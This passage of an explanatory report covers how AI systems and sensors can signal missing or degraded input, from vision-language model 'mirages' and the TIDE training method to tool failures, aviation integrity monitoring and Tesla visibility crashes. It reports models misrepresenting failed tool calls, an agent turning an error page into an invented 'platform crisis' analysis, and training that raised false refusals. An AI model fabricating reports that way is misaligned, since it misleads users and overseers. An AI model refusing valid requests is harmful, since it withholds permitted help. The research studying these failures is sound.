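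The same three models did much better when the prompt made them classify the image as related or unrelated before answering, accepting between 15% and 24% of the invalid inputs. So they could often detect the mismatch, but an ordinary prompt didn't lead them to act on it. None of these tests covers the newest models of late 2026.

Missing text can cause a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations, GPT-5.4 asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 and is worse at asking when information may be missing.

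### Why training allows it

In October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, proposed a two-part explanation. The first part concerns how little a model may lose by ignoring images. Training penalises a model according to how low a probability it gave the correct answer. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer, and let *H* be entropy, which measures the average uncertainty that remains. The best model that ignores the image then has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it, by

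*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose every training question asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the X-ray always makes the answer clear. If half of the X-rays show a fracture, ignoring them adds an average of one bit of loss per question. If 90% do, it adds only 0.47 bits, because answering "90% likely" every time already works well. At 99%, it adds 0.08 bits, and training puts very little pressure on the model to look at the X-ray.

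Images improve accuracy much more in some fields than in others. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models questions from ten sets, with and without the images. On average, the image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points for scanned documents but by only three for microscopy. Without the image, the models answered 39% of the document questions and 86% of the microscopy questions. This pattern fits the theory, although question format may explain much of the difference. The microscopy questions were multiple choice, while most of the document questions were not, and the relationship almost vanished among multiple-choice questions alone.

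The formula also doesn't explain why a model that normally uses images would describe one that isn't there. The second part of the explanation deals with this. Ordinary training data contain no absent images, so a model's behaviour without an image has no effect on its training penalty. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap with the images that usually accompany such a question:

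*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = sum over *v* of *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) × *p*(*v* | *q*).

If 80% of the mole photographs in the training data showed melanoma, a model that worked this way would diagnose melanoma after 80% of failed uploads. This would explain the bias towards disease, since people tend to collect medical images that show something wrong. But the researchers assumed this formula rather than deriving it from how models work.

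### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues then designed a training method, TIDE, with one stage for each part of the explanation. The first stage trains the component that passes image information to the language model. For each question it compares five candidates: the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image from another field, and two images that belong to other questions. Each candidate gets a score *s* for how closely its internal representation matches that of the question. With *s*₀ as the score of the right image, the penalty is

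−ln[exp(*s*₀ ÷ 0.2) ÷ sum over all five of exp(*s* ÷ 0.2)].

A model that ignored the images would give all five the same score, and its penalty would be ln 5, or about 1.61. If the right image scored 0.6 and the others scored 0.2 each, the penalty would be about 0.43.

The second stage trains the language model itself on 3,000 questions, each paired with four different images. For the right image, the target response is the correct answer. For a black image, it is a statement that the image is blank. For the two wrong images, one of the same kind as the right image and one from another field, it is a statement that the image does not show what the question asks about.

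The researchers applied this method to ten models, some more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 trained versions. They tested each on 1,000 new questions, again in four forms. The models answered between 45.0% and 88.2% of the invalid inputs as though the image supported the question before training, and between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. Another model judged the replies, using a description of the image that each model had received. On a sample that humans also judged, it caught nearly all the mirages but also flagged many acceptable replies, so the true rates are probably lower.

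For the model they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average over four seeds shows where the remaining errors were.

| Image that came with the question | Unsupported answers before training | Unsupported answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

People also have difficulty with cases where the image is the wrong one but of the right kind. Two human judges disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with only 13 of 140 cases with black images.

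However, the model also declined more questions about the right image. Its false refusal rate rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across the four seeds, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0%. The seeds with the fewest unsupported answers had the most false refusals. In one version of another model, InternVL3-8B, unsupported answers fell to 2.9%, but false refusals reached 44.3% and accuracy on the right images dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

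Engineers can adjust this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen version, this cut false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% on a separate set of questions, while unsupported answers rose from about 6% to about 10%.

### What the theorem covers

Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores images cannot be optimal under one kind of contrast between images, provided that images add some information about the answer. This contrast scores each image by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with no image. The contrast they used in the first stage scores the match between image and question without using the answer, so the theorem does not cover it.

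A model trained on the theorem's contrast still answered invalid inputs at close to the original rate. The contrast compares images only with one another. The "no image" term is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the model's response to a missing image remains untrained.

The second stage seems to account for most of the improvement. Alone, it reduced Qwen's rate of unsupported answers to about 6% on the development questions. The first stage alone raised the rate on the main test from 45.0% to 72.6%. The researchers did not try the second stage alone on the other models, so its share of the improvement there is unknown.

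### The examples have to change the image

To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage on different selections and tested each version on the development questions.

| Training examples | Unsupported answers: black image | Unsupported answers: wrong image, same kind | Unsupported answers: wrong image, another field | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
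| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right images and both kinds of wrong image | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |

Further training only on questions paired with the right image made the problem far worse, and the model then answered nearly every invalid input. Training with black images led it to decline black images but almost no other invalid inputs.

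The last row shows the result of generic refusal training, which taught the model to decline questions it could not answer from a good image. The model then answered 77% of the invalid inputs overall, compared with 45% for the original model. The result was similar with two more seeds. A model can pass this kind of training by learning which questions to refuse, without checking whether the image belongs to the question. TIDE keeps the question fixed and changes the image, so the model cannot use the question's wording to decide when to decline. Random wrong images worked about as well as carefully selected ones.

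The training did carry over to some new conditions. On another team's benchmark, TIDE reduced unsupported answers from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. Training with the second stage alone also made the model decline more often as the researchers blurred the right image, from 22% of the time to 75%, although none of the four kinds of training example used blurred images. This is encouraging for a vehicle in fog, whose camera image gets worse gradually. But the test doesn't show whether the model stopped answering at the point where the blur hid the answer.

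A separate program can also block mismatched images before the model replies. On Qwen, one such filter allowed about as many unsupported answers as TIDE did, with slightly fewer false refusals. But the filtered model answered 38% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 45% for the TIDE-trained model, because a filter can only discard answers. The original model answered 55% correctly. In nine of 13 other comparisons, with false-refusal rates matched, TIDE allowed clearly fewer unsupported answers than the filter. The filter allowed clearly fewer in one.

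### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may reveal a bad input even when its reply does not. Miah and colleagues trained a probe to read this activity in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the probe separated matching images from mismatched ones with an AUROC of 0.903. At another layer, which they had not tuned, the AUROC was 0.813.

Checking whether the model gives consistent answers worked much worse. Miah and colleagues sampled 11 answers to the same question and measured how much their meanings varied. This measure had an AUROC of only 0.606. A model that fills in a typical image may well fill in a similar one each time, so agreement among its answers is weak evidence that it had the right input.

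In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a less obvious problem, in which the model has the right image but may not be using it. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same reply with the image removed, and grounded if, without the image, the model said it could not answer. To keep a probe from relying on the topic, they paired two phrasings of the same question about the same image, one labelled mirage-like and the other grounded.

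In two open models, simple probes on the main layers classified these answers correctly 57% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that read only the text of the replies did worse on the same pairs. Probes that received the difference between the model's activity with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% on one set of radiology questions. Their higher accuracy is less surprising because the labels also came from comparing replies with and without the image.

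Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it builds a false image internally and answers from that. If so, removing textual clues from training data would help only with the first kind. Their evidence is that probes worked best on the radiology questions, which people usually can't answer without the image. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they did not alter the internal activity to see whether the answers changed. These probes can't be used to detect a missing image, because they were trained on cases where the image was present.

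### When a software tool fails

A language model that acts through software depends on tools such as search engines and databases for information about the world, just as a vision-language model depends on images. OpenAI tested models with a web-browsing tool that returned an error on every call. GPT-5.1 misrepresented what had happened in 9.4% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 9.1%, well below the rates for missing charts. The tests differ in other ways, but one plausible reason is that a failed call returns an explicit error, whereas nothing in the request indicates that a chart is missing.

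In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) studied failures in a language-model agent that runs continuously and sends its user reports. In one case, a web request failed and the agent turned the error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". In another, it invented instructions for repairing the operating system from an outdated alert. In an earlier study of 22 failures in this agent, Wu found that a person reading the reports had discovered about 70% of the failures, often because something looked shallow or inconsistent. Thousands of automated tests had passed during most of these failures.

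Wu then built a program to do part of that reading. It uses five fixed rules to check a report for signs such as error codes. If a rule fires, a language model examines the report and must quote the evidence word for word. In a test, the rules caught all six known examples and raised no false alarms on four clean ones, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. The program raised no alarms in 12 days of live use, so its accuracy in practice is unknown.

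The program also made the kind of mistake it was meant to catch. It read only the beginning and end of long reports, and the language model wrongly concluded that one report had been cut short at the point where the excerpt stopped. To correct this, Wu told the model when it was reading an excerpt.

A program that reads reports could fully detect only three of the 24 failures on the full list, and partly detect another five. The other 16 left no sign in the text, for example when a process died silently or someone forgot to deploy a change. All these cases come from one system, and Wu built both the system and its monitor, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

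### Which gaps leave a trace

Whether training can help depends on whether the gap changes what the model receives.

| What went wrong | Trace in the model's input | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No image arrived | Yes | Count the attachments |
| The image is black | Yes | Measure the variation between pixels |
| The image is from another field | Nearly always | Compare the image with the question |
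| The X-ray belongs to another patient | Only if some detail conflicts with the question | Match the patient numbers |
| A tool returned an error page | Yes | Read the status code before the model reads the page |
| A search returned an empty list | Ambiguous | Search for something that is known to exist |
| A price is out of date | Only if the result includes a date | Request the date, or ask a second source |
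| A tool returned a plausible wrong figure | Often none | Ask an independent source |

The X-ray case shows why the errors that remain after TIDE are hard to eliminate. If the question is whether there is a fracture, another patient's X-ray fits it perfectly. On one set of chest X-ray questions, the image-matching score that Miah and colleagues developed detected wrong X-rays no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.497. When a question contains more detail, such as a reference to white structures that form an X, the model can check whether the image shows them.

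The failed web request in Wu's example came with an error code. Once the model had turned the error page into a fluent analysis, the next program had much less evidence that the request had failed. Checking the raw result is therefore more reliable than checking the finished report.

An empty list from a search tool may mean that nothing matched or that the tool is broken. Suppose the tool is broken 2% of the time. When broken, it returns an empty list for every query, and when working, it returns one for 5% of queries. After an empty list, there is a 29% chance that the tool is broken. The agent can check by searching for a document it has already opened. If the search finds the document, the tool works.

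Engineers could adapt TIDE's second stage to tools. They would take records of successful tasks, replace some tool results with error pages, empty lists or the results of other queries, and train the agent to report the problem. The experiments with images suggest that each kind of failure would need its own examples, since practice with black images helped little with wrong images.

Training with labels would not work for an outdated price with no date on it, because the agent can't learn to tell apart results that look alike. A better fix is to change the tool to return the date with the price.

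## A calibrated "I cannot see this" signal

A chatbot that never received a chart only has to report that the chart is missing. The vehicle in the fog has a harder report to make, because its camera image did arrive and may or may not show a stalled car. The software that sets the vehicle's speed needs to know how likely a stalled car is, and how likely the sensors would be to show one in the current conditions. With the earlier figures, a silent obstacle sensor should lead to these reports:

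| | Clear air | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an obstacle is present | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the sensor fires if there is one | 95% | 5% |
| Chance that the sensor fires if there isn't | 5% | 5% |

The last row is there because a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

### Why one score is not enough

Many systems output a single confidence score. Imagine a road with so many breakdowns that one stretch in 54 has an obstacle. In clear air, a silent reading lowers the risk there to 1 in 1,000, the same as on the foggy road. A score of "99.9% clear" would describe both roads, but the vehicle should respond differently on each. In clear air, a second independent silent reading would lower the risk to about 1 in 19,000, so it makes sense to look again. In fog, the risk stays at 1 in 1,000 however often the vehicle looks, so it has to slow down, stop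 or get its information elsewhere.

Agreement between models cannot replace the missing figure. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes a road test in which a person partly blocked a stop sign as a car approached at 25 miles per hour. The detection models at first agreed that there was no sign.

Xu and Sankar measured the miss rate for their camera directly by degrading images of a known vehicle in stages and counting how often a separate detector missed it. The miss rate was 4% for a clean image of a vehicle straight ahead, 14% for one 20 to 30 degrees to the side, and 97% under the heaviest noise. Using these rates, their combined camera and microphone system kept its hazard awareness score above 0.87 at every level of degradation. The score for the camera alone fell to 0.03.

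Other researchers build similar figures into their designs. Williams proposes models that use named factors, such as glare, to predict how uncertain perception will be. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) uses a function that gives the probability of detecting an unsafe area at each position around a robot. It uses this function to derive a limit on the chance that the robot will enter an unsafe area without detecting it.

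A cruder option is to ignore a sensor when it seems unreliable. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), the agent disregards its vision model when that model is too uncertain, and treats every possible value as equally likely. When the agent uses these equal probabilities as evidence, its earlier belief doesn't change, which is correct for a blind sensor. If they replaced that belief, the agent would assume a 50% chance of a stalled car on every foggy stretch.

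### How a calibrated average can hide the fog

Suppose one stretch in ten is foggy, and obstacles are equally common in fog and in clear air. Over 10 million stretches, the sensor stays silent about 9.49 million times, and 1,400 of those stretches have an obstacle, 950 of them in fog. A monitor that reports a risk of 1 in 6,800 after every silent reading is therefore calibrated, but it overstates the risk in clear air almost threefold and understates the risk in fog almost sevenfold.

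Engineers who check calibration across all weather conditions combined will find nothing wrong with this monitor. They would find the problem by grouping the results by visibility, but only if they suspected that visibility mattered and had recorded it.

### Stop or go

Suppose stopping costs 1 and a collision costs 5,000, and a vehicle that drives on will hit any obstacle that is there. After a silent reading, the expected loss from driving on is

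5,000 × 1/19,000 ≈ 0.26 in clear air, and 5,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 in fog.

The vehicle should therefore drive on in clear air and stop in fog. The break-even risk is 1 in 5,000. A vehicle that used the average risk of 1 in 6,800 would calculate a loss of 0.74 and drive on in both cases, even though its monitor is calibrated.

The miss rate determines when the vehicle can no longer safely rely on a silent reading. If the sensor still fires on 5% of empty stretches, the risk of an obstacle after a silent reading reaches 1 in 5,000 once the sensor misses about 19% of obstacles. The vehicle should stop at that point, long before the fog makes the sensor miss every obstacle.

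The monitor should report probabilities rather than a decision to stop, because the penalties vary. Stopping on a motorway in fog, for example, could cause a collision from behind. If that raised the penalty for stopping to 6, driving on would be better than stopping.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that an agent loses by being unable to tell situations apart only when no single action is best in all of them. A vehicle that has to stop at a red light anyway loses nothing by missing a stalled car beyond it. On the open road, compared with a vehicle that could see through fog, it loses an average of about 5 units per stretch if it drives on (0.001 × 4,999, the extra penalty for hitting an obstacle) and about 1 unit if it stops (0.999 × 1, the penalty for stopping unnecessarily). An accurate signal cannot remove the 1-unit loss, but it can keep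 the vehicle from driving on and losing 5.

### How satellite navigation handles it

Aviation has the most developed signal of this kind. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the distances to several satellites, and an error in one distance can shift the position without any obvious sign. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses spare satellites to check for such errors. According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, the aviation community has known of RAIM since the late 1980s, but RAIM supports only lateral guidance. An advanced version may add vertical guidance, where an undetected error is more dangerous.

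The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* gives the requirements for LPV-200, a runway approach in which an aircraft can descend on instruments to about 200 feet.

| Term | Meaning | Requirement for LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest position error that is acceptable | 35 m vertically, 40 m horizontally |
| Time to alert | How quickly a warning must follow a larger error | 6 seconds |
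| Integrity risk | The chance of a larger error without a timely warning | At most 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Continuity risk | The chance of losing the service unexpectedly | At most 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

The continuity requirement keeps designers from meeting the integrity requirement with a receiver that constantly raises alarms.

A receiver cannot measure its true error, so it calculates a protection level. The probability that the error exceeds this distance without an alarm is no greater than the integrity risk. If the protection level is above the alert limit for an approach, the aircraft cannot use the receiver for that approach, even if every satellite seems to be working.

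To find faults, the receiver calculates its position with all the satellites, then again without each satellite or group that might be faulty. It raises an alarm if any of these positions differs too much from the full one. The vertical protection level *V* is the solution of

2*Q*(*V* ÷ *σ*₀) + sum over *k* of *p*ₖ × *Q*((*V* − *T*ₖ) ÷ *σ*ₖ) = allowed risk.

*Q*(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed error is more than *x* standard deviations above its average. *σ*₀ is the standard deviation of the position calculated from all the satellites, and *σ*ₖ is the standard deviation of the position calculated without the suspect ones. *p*ₖ is the probability of fault *k*, and *T*ₖ is the difference between the two positions that triggers an alarm. The first term covers flights with no fault. Each other term allows for a fault that shifts the position by slightly too little to trigger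 the alarm.

Suppose ten satellites are in view, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault during the approach, and the whole risk allowance goes to vertical error. If the satellites are well spread across the sky, *σ*₀ might be 1.5 metres and *σ*ₖ 2 metres. With false alarms limited to 4 in a million, the protection level is then about 12 metres, well within the limit of 35 metres. If the satellites are badly placed, the standard deviations might be 3 and 6 metres, and the protection level rises to about 44 metres. This second result shows that the receiver could miss a dangerous failure with the satellites in those positions, though no satellite has failed in either case.

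These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- Someone has to supply the fault probabilities. Past records are too short to prove that they are low enough, so the chapter also requires satellite operators to publish commitments, such as how quickly they will remove a fault.
- Ordinary errors must stay within a known normal distribution, apart from a limited bias.
- Faults that affect a whole group of satellites can produce measurements that are wrong but agree with one another, and a check within that group cannot detect them. This type of fault has occurred twice in Russia's GLONASS system. Engineers rely on the assumption that two separate systems will almost never fail this way at once.

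The receiver cannot check for a fault when too few satellites would remain to calculate a position without the suspect ones. It then subtracts the fault's full probability from the risk allowance. The vehicle in the fog can treat the stalled car the same way: it cannot check for one, so it counts the full 1 in 1,000 probability as risk, which is five times the break-even level.

RAIM does not cover hazards that its model leaves out. The probabilities of all the listed conditions, including no fault, must add up to one, so an unlisted fault adds nothing to the protection level.

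### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Engineers write RAIM's list of faults, but an agent might also learn the limits of its knowledge from experience. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict version of this. At each step the learner receives an input and must either predict the output to within a margin *ε* or answer "I don't know", in which case it observes the output, possibly with noise. A single wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must not exceed *δ*. The learner can also answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

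In one of their examples, one of the regulars at a bar starts a fight whenever present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict whether there will be a fight but doesn't know who the two people are. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorised the result for each might have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times. A better learner lists the 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, and predicts only when all the remaining pairs give the same answer. The outcome after each "I don't know" rules out at least one pair, so this learner says it at most 89 times.

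A learner needs more labelled trials when its observations are noisy. To estimate how often a sensor fires in fog to within *ε*, with confidence 1 − *δ*, the simplest such learner needs ln(2 ÷ *δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²) trials. For an estimate within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, that is 738 trials.

A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when certain features out of 40 are all present. A learner that is allowed to guess can find the rule after at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong could have to answer "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

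The guarantee of accuracy holds only if the true rule is among those the learner considers. Suppose Ann and Bob both start fights, but the learner assumes there is only one troublemaker. After seeing a fight when Ann was there alone, it could rule out every pair that doesn't include her as troublemaker, and then identify the peacemaker. From then on it never answers "I don't know", so nobody corrects it when it predicts a quiet evening with Bob. A hidden ambulance is even harder to handle, because no rule based on the agent's inputs can distinguish a street with a hidden ambulance from an ordinary one.

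### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction allows a model to make some errors. The model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should abstain, given a penalty for abstaining. The stop-or-go calculation applies the same principle. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv used selective prediction on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By answering for only 60% of the images, their system cut its error rate to 2%, counting an answer as wrong when the right label was not among its top five guesses.

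A vehicle's errors have to be weighted by the harm they could cause, rather than counted equally. "No obstacle" is correct on 99.9% of foggy stretches, so a vehicle that only had to keep its error rate below 1% could give that answer every time.

A model's confidence also may not fall when evidence disappears. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* warns that a confidence threshold can trade coverage for accuracy smoothly and still not respond to lost evidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) adds that in unfamiliar conditions a confidence threshold can reject too many cases or accept ones it should reject. Selective prediction therefore catches an unrepresented hazard only if it happens to lower the model's confidence.

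### Conformal guarantees and changing weather

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Engineers set aside labelled cases, such as recordings of roads with obstacles, and measure how strongly the sensor responded to each. They set the alarm threshold low enough to catch the required share of these cases, say 90%, plus a small allowance for the limited number of cases. The next obstacle will trigger the alarm with at least 90% probability, provided that it is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability.

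A related method, conformal risk control, does the same for the average of other losses. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that the method needs no other assumption about the data's distribution and could apply to a loss that penalises both errors and abstentions.

These guarantees don't require the model to be right, so in a limited sense they can cover a hazard the model never represented. If ambulances appear in the calibration data at their usual rate and with correct labels, the errors they cause count towards the average, but the guarantee doesn't identify which street has the ambulance.

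A change in the weather can break the guarantee even if the sensor stays the same. Suppose a tenth of the calibration cases are foggy, and the alarm catches 99% of obstacles in clear air but only 9% in fog. The average is the guaranteed 90%. If winter raises the share of fog to 40%, the average falls to 63%. The new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the guarantee no longer applies, but the method itself does not detect this.

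*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) controls risk within groups of cases. If fog were calibrated as its own group, the alarm could reach 90% there only by also sounding on about 90% of empty stretches, which would show that the sensor is blind in fog. But someone has to define the group first and collect enough labelled cases in it.

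*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) deals with conditions that change over time by updating a model with each new period's labelled data, which may arrive in a batch after the period ends. Labels that arrive after the first foggy week can improve the vehicle's later decisions, but not the ones it made that week.

### Asking for help before a mistake that cannot be undone

Some agents can ask for help instead of answering or abstaining. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. The agent's overall score is the product of its probabilities of avoiding an irreparable mistake at each step. It aims to avoid such mistakes almost as reliably as the mentor would, while asking less and less often.

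They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and asking about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks in 1,000 of them. In the rest it has to guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. If each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps is roughly 1 in 77,000.

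The impossibility result holds even though the model assumes that advice about one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can succeed if the mentor's way of choosing actions is also simple enough to learn. It then follows what it has learned, but asks for help when the current input is too far from every input where the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and how often it asks approach zero.

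*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions have permanent effects. The limit on how often the agent asks for help can shrink very slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, it shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power −1/22, where *T* is the number of steps. Over a million steps, that factor falls only to about a half. Plaut and colleagues point out that an initial set of recorded examples could help considerably.

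The results don't cover hazards that the agent has no feature to represent, because Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state and can measure perfectly how similar two states are. An agent that can't detect a hidden ambulance would measure zero distance between that street and an ordinary one, so it would follow the mentor's advice for the ordinary street and never ask the mentor for help.

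Questions are most useful before the agent acts. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a wrong statement in a chat can be corrected, but an agent that has deleted a record or sent a payment may not be able to undo it, and its later steps build on the mistake. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that an agent that never asks first keeps making errors in proportion to the number of ambiguous tasks. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the upper bound on its chance of error. Asking helps only if the agent recognises that the task is ambiguous and the person knows the answer.

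### A third verdict

Software that checks a running system can return "unknown" when its evidence is incomplete, as the monitors of Cimatti and colleagues do. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that some monitors must have this option. If a monitor combines reports from several machines and an attacker can block messages, it cannot guarantee at once that it will avoid false verdicts, give a definite answer and meet every deadline. When a crucial report is missing at the deadline, the attacker may have blocked it or the machine may never have sent it, and the monitor has received the same messages either way.

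Their verdict combines a finding of "violation", "no violation" or "unknown" with a rating of how complete the evidence is. If any evidence is unaccounted for, "no violation" automatically becomes "unknown". A "violation" finding can be valid even when the evidence is incomplete, because the attacker can block reports but cannot forge them.

To measure completeness, each machine numbers its reports and regularly sends its latest number. A gap in the numbers shows that a report is missing or delayed. If no update arrives within a set time, the monitor marks that machine's reports as unavailable. In tests on a swarm of four robots with nine incidents, checks on each robot alone gave a false all-clear in all nine, a central monitor without these measures did so in three, and the new method did so in none. The regular updates made up less than 7% of the data sent. Without these updates, the monitor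 gave a false all-clear at 25 of 72 checks.

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) develops a logic for working out which properties a monitor can still check when a channel loses, reorders, repeats or corrupts messages. Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, for instance, sometimes arrive out of order.

Completeness here means that every report arrived, whether or not the reports show the hazard. A camera that delivers every frame of a foggy road has a complete record, and so does a smoke alarm in a room full of carbon monoxide, which it cannot detect. To account for fog, the completeness rating would also have to include the camera's miss rate.

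### Scoring the signal

If a score counted only collisions, a vehicle that always stops would rank first because it never drives into anything. Kekatos and colleagues rule out a monitor that similarly always returns "unknown" by requiring a correct, definite verdict within a bounded time whenever no evidence is missing. Training can also make a system abstain too often. For example, TIDE made vision-language models refuse more questions when they were given the right image.

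*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that a single score for answers and abstentions can mislead, because a higher score may reflect how much credit an abstention gets instead of better decisions. The paper recommends comparing the error rates of systems that answer the same share of questions, or averaging the error rate over all shares. A system that always abstains then has no answers to compare.

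For the vehicle, the losses from stopping and colliding can determine the value of an abstention. The table shows the average loss per stretch when one stretch in ten is foggy.

| How the vehicle decides | Average loss per stretch |
|---|---|
| Always drives on | 5.00 |
| Always stops | 1.00 |
| Stops only when the sensor fires | 0.75 |
| Stops when the sensor fires, and always in dense fog | 0.37 |
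| Knows where every obstacle is | 0.001 |

Always stopping does badly because most of the roads are clear. It would be the best available policy on a test with only fog, and such a test could not distinguish a vehicle that recognises fog from one that never moves. It would also be the best policy in all weathers if the penalty for stopping were less than about 0.26, so engineers must not set that penalty too low.

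The stated chance of detection needs its own test, because a vehicle can make the right decision even when that figure is badly wrong. Engineers can place a dummy car on a test track, record the monitor's estimate of how likely the sensor is to fire, and then check whether it fires. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the sensor fires and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and stating the true probability gives the lowest score on average.

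Suppose half the trials are in clear air and half in dense fog. A monitor that correctly reports 95% in clear air and 5% in fog has an average score of about 0.05. One that always reports 5%, in effect that it can never see, scores 0.45, as does one that always reports 95%. One that always reports 50% scores 0.25. Repeating the trials without the dummy car tests the reported false-alarm rate, and records from ordinary roads can test the reported chance that an obstacle is present.

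Engineers should publish these scores separately for each condition, since a good average could again hide poor scores in fog. They can also use the results as training labels, because they know in every trial whether the dummy car was there. But a monitor that scores well on stalled cars may give no useful warning of a missing manhole cover, which would need separate trials.

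## Driving systems that must warn when they cannot see

Much of the evidence about whether driving systems recognise poor visibility on public roads comes from crashes, and the most detailed inquiry concerns Tesla. About 3.2 million of its cars in the United States have Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. The driver is supposed to take over when the software can't cope, so they need a warning when the cameras no longer show the road well. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating since October 2024 whether drivers get that warning.

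### From cameras and radar to cameras alone

Tesla's driver assistance once combined cameras with radar. According to Motor Authority, Tesla dropped radar from the North American Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021, and from the Model S and Model X in February 2022. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued at the time that radar and cameras sometimes disagree, and that it was better to rely on cameras because they are more precise. But without radar, Tesla could no longer check one sensor against the other.

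As it made the change, Tesla introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when something has impaired the cameras and alert the driver. It deals with one half of the two-part signal described earlier, the chance that the sensors would show an obstacle if one were there.

### Nine crashes

NHTSA has identified nine crashes in which Tesla's FSD was in use and visibility was poor, including a fatal one on 28 November 2023. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

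Tesla began work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This is weak support for the update, since "affected" need not mean "prevented", and the analysis implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA's concern covers the original and updated systems. In March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

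These findings are good evidence that the system can miss glare and airborne dust. They don't show how often it does so, because NHTSA looked at crashes and has published no count of the times the system gave a useful warning. NHTSA also believes the count of nine may be too low, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can pursue a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, and the agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

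### From obscurity to alert

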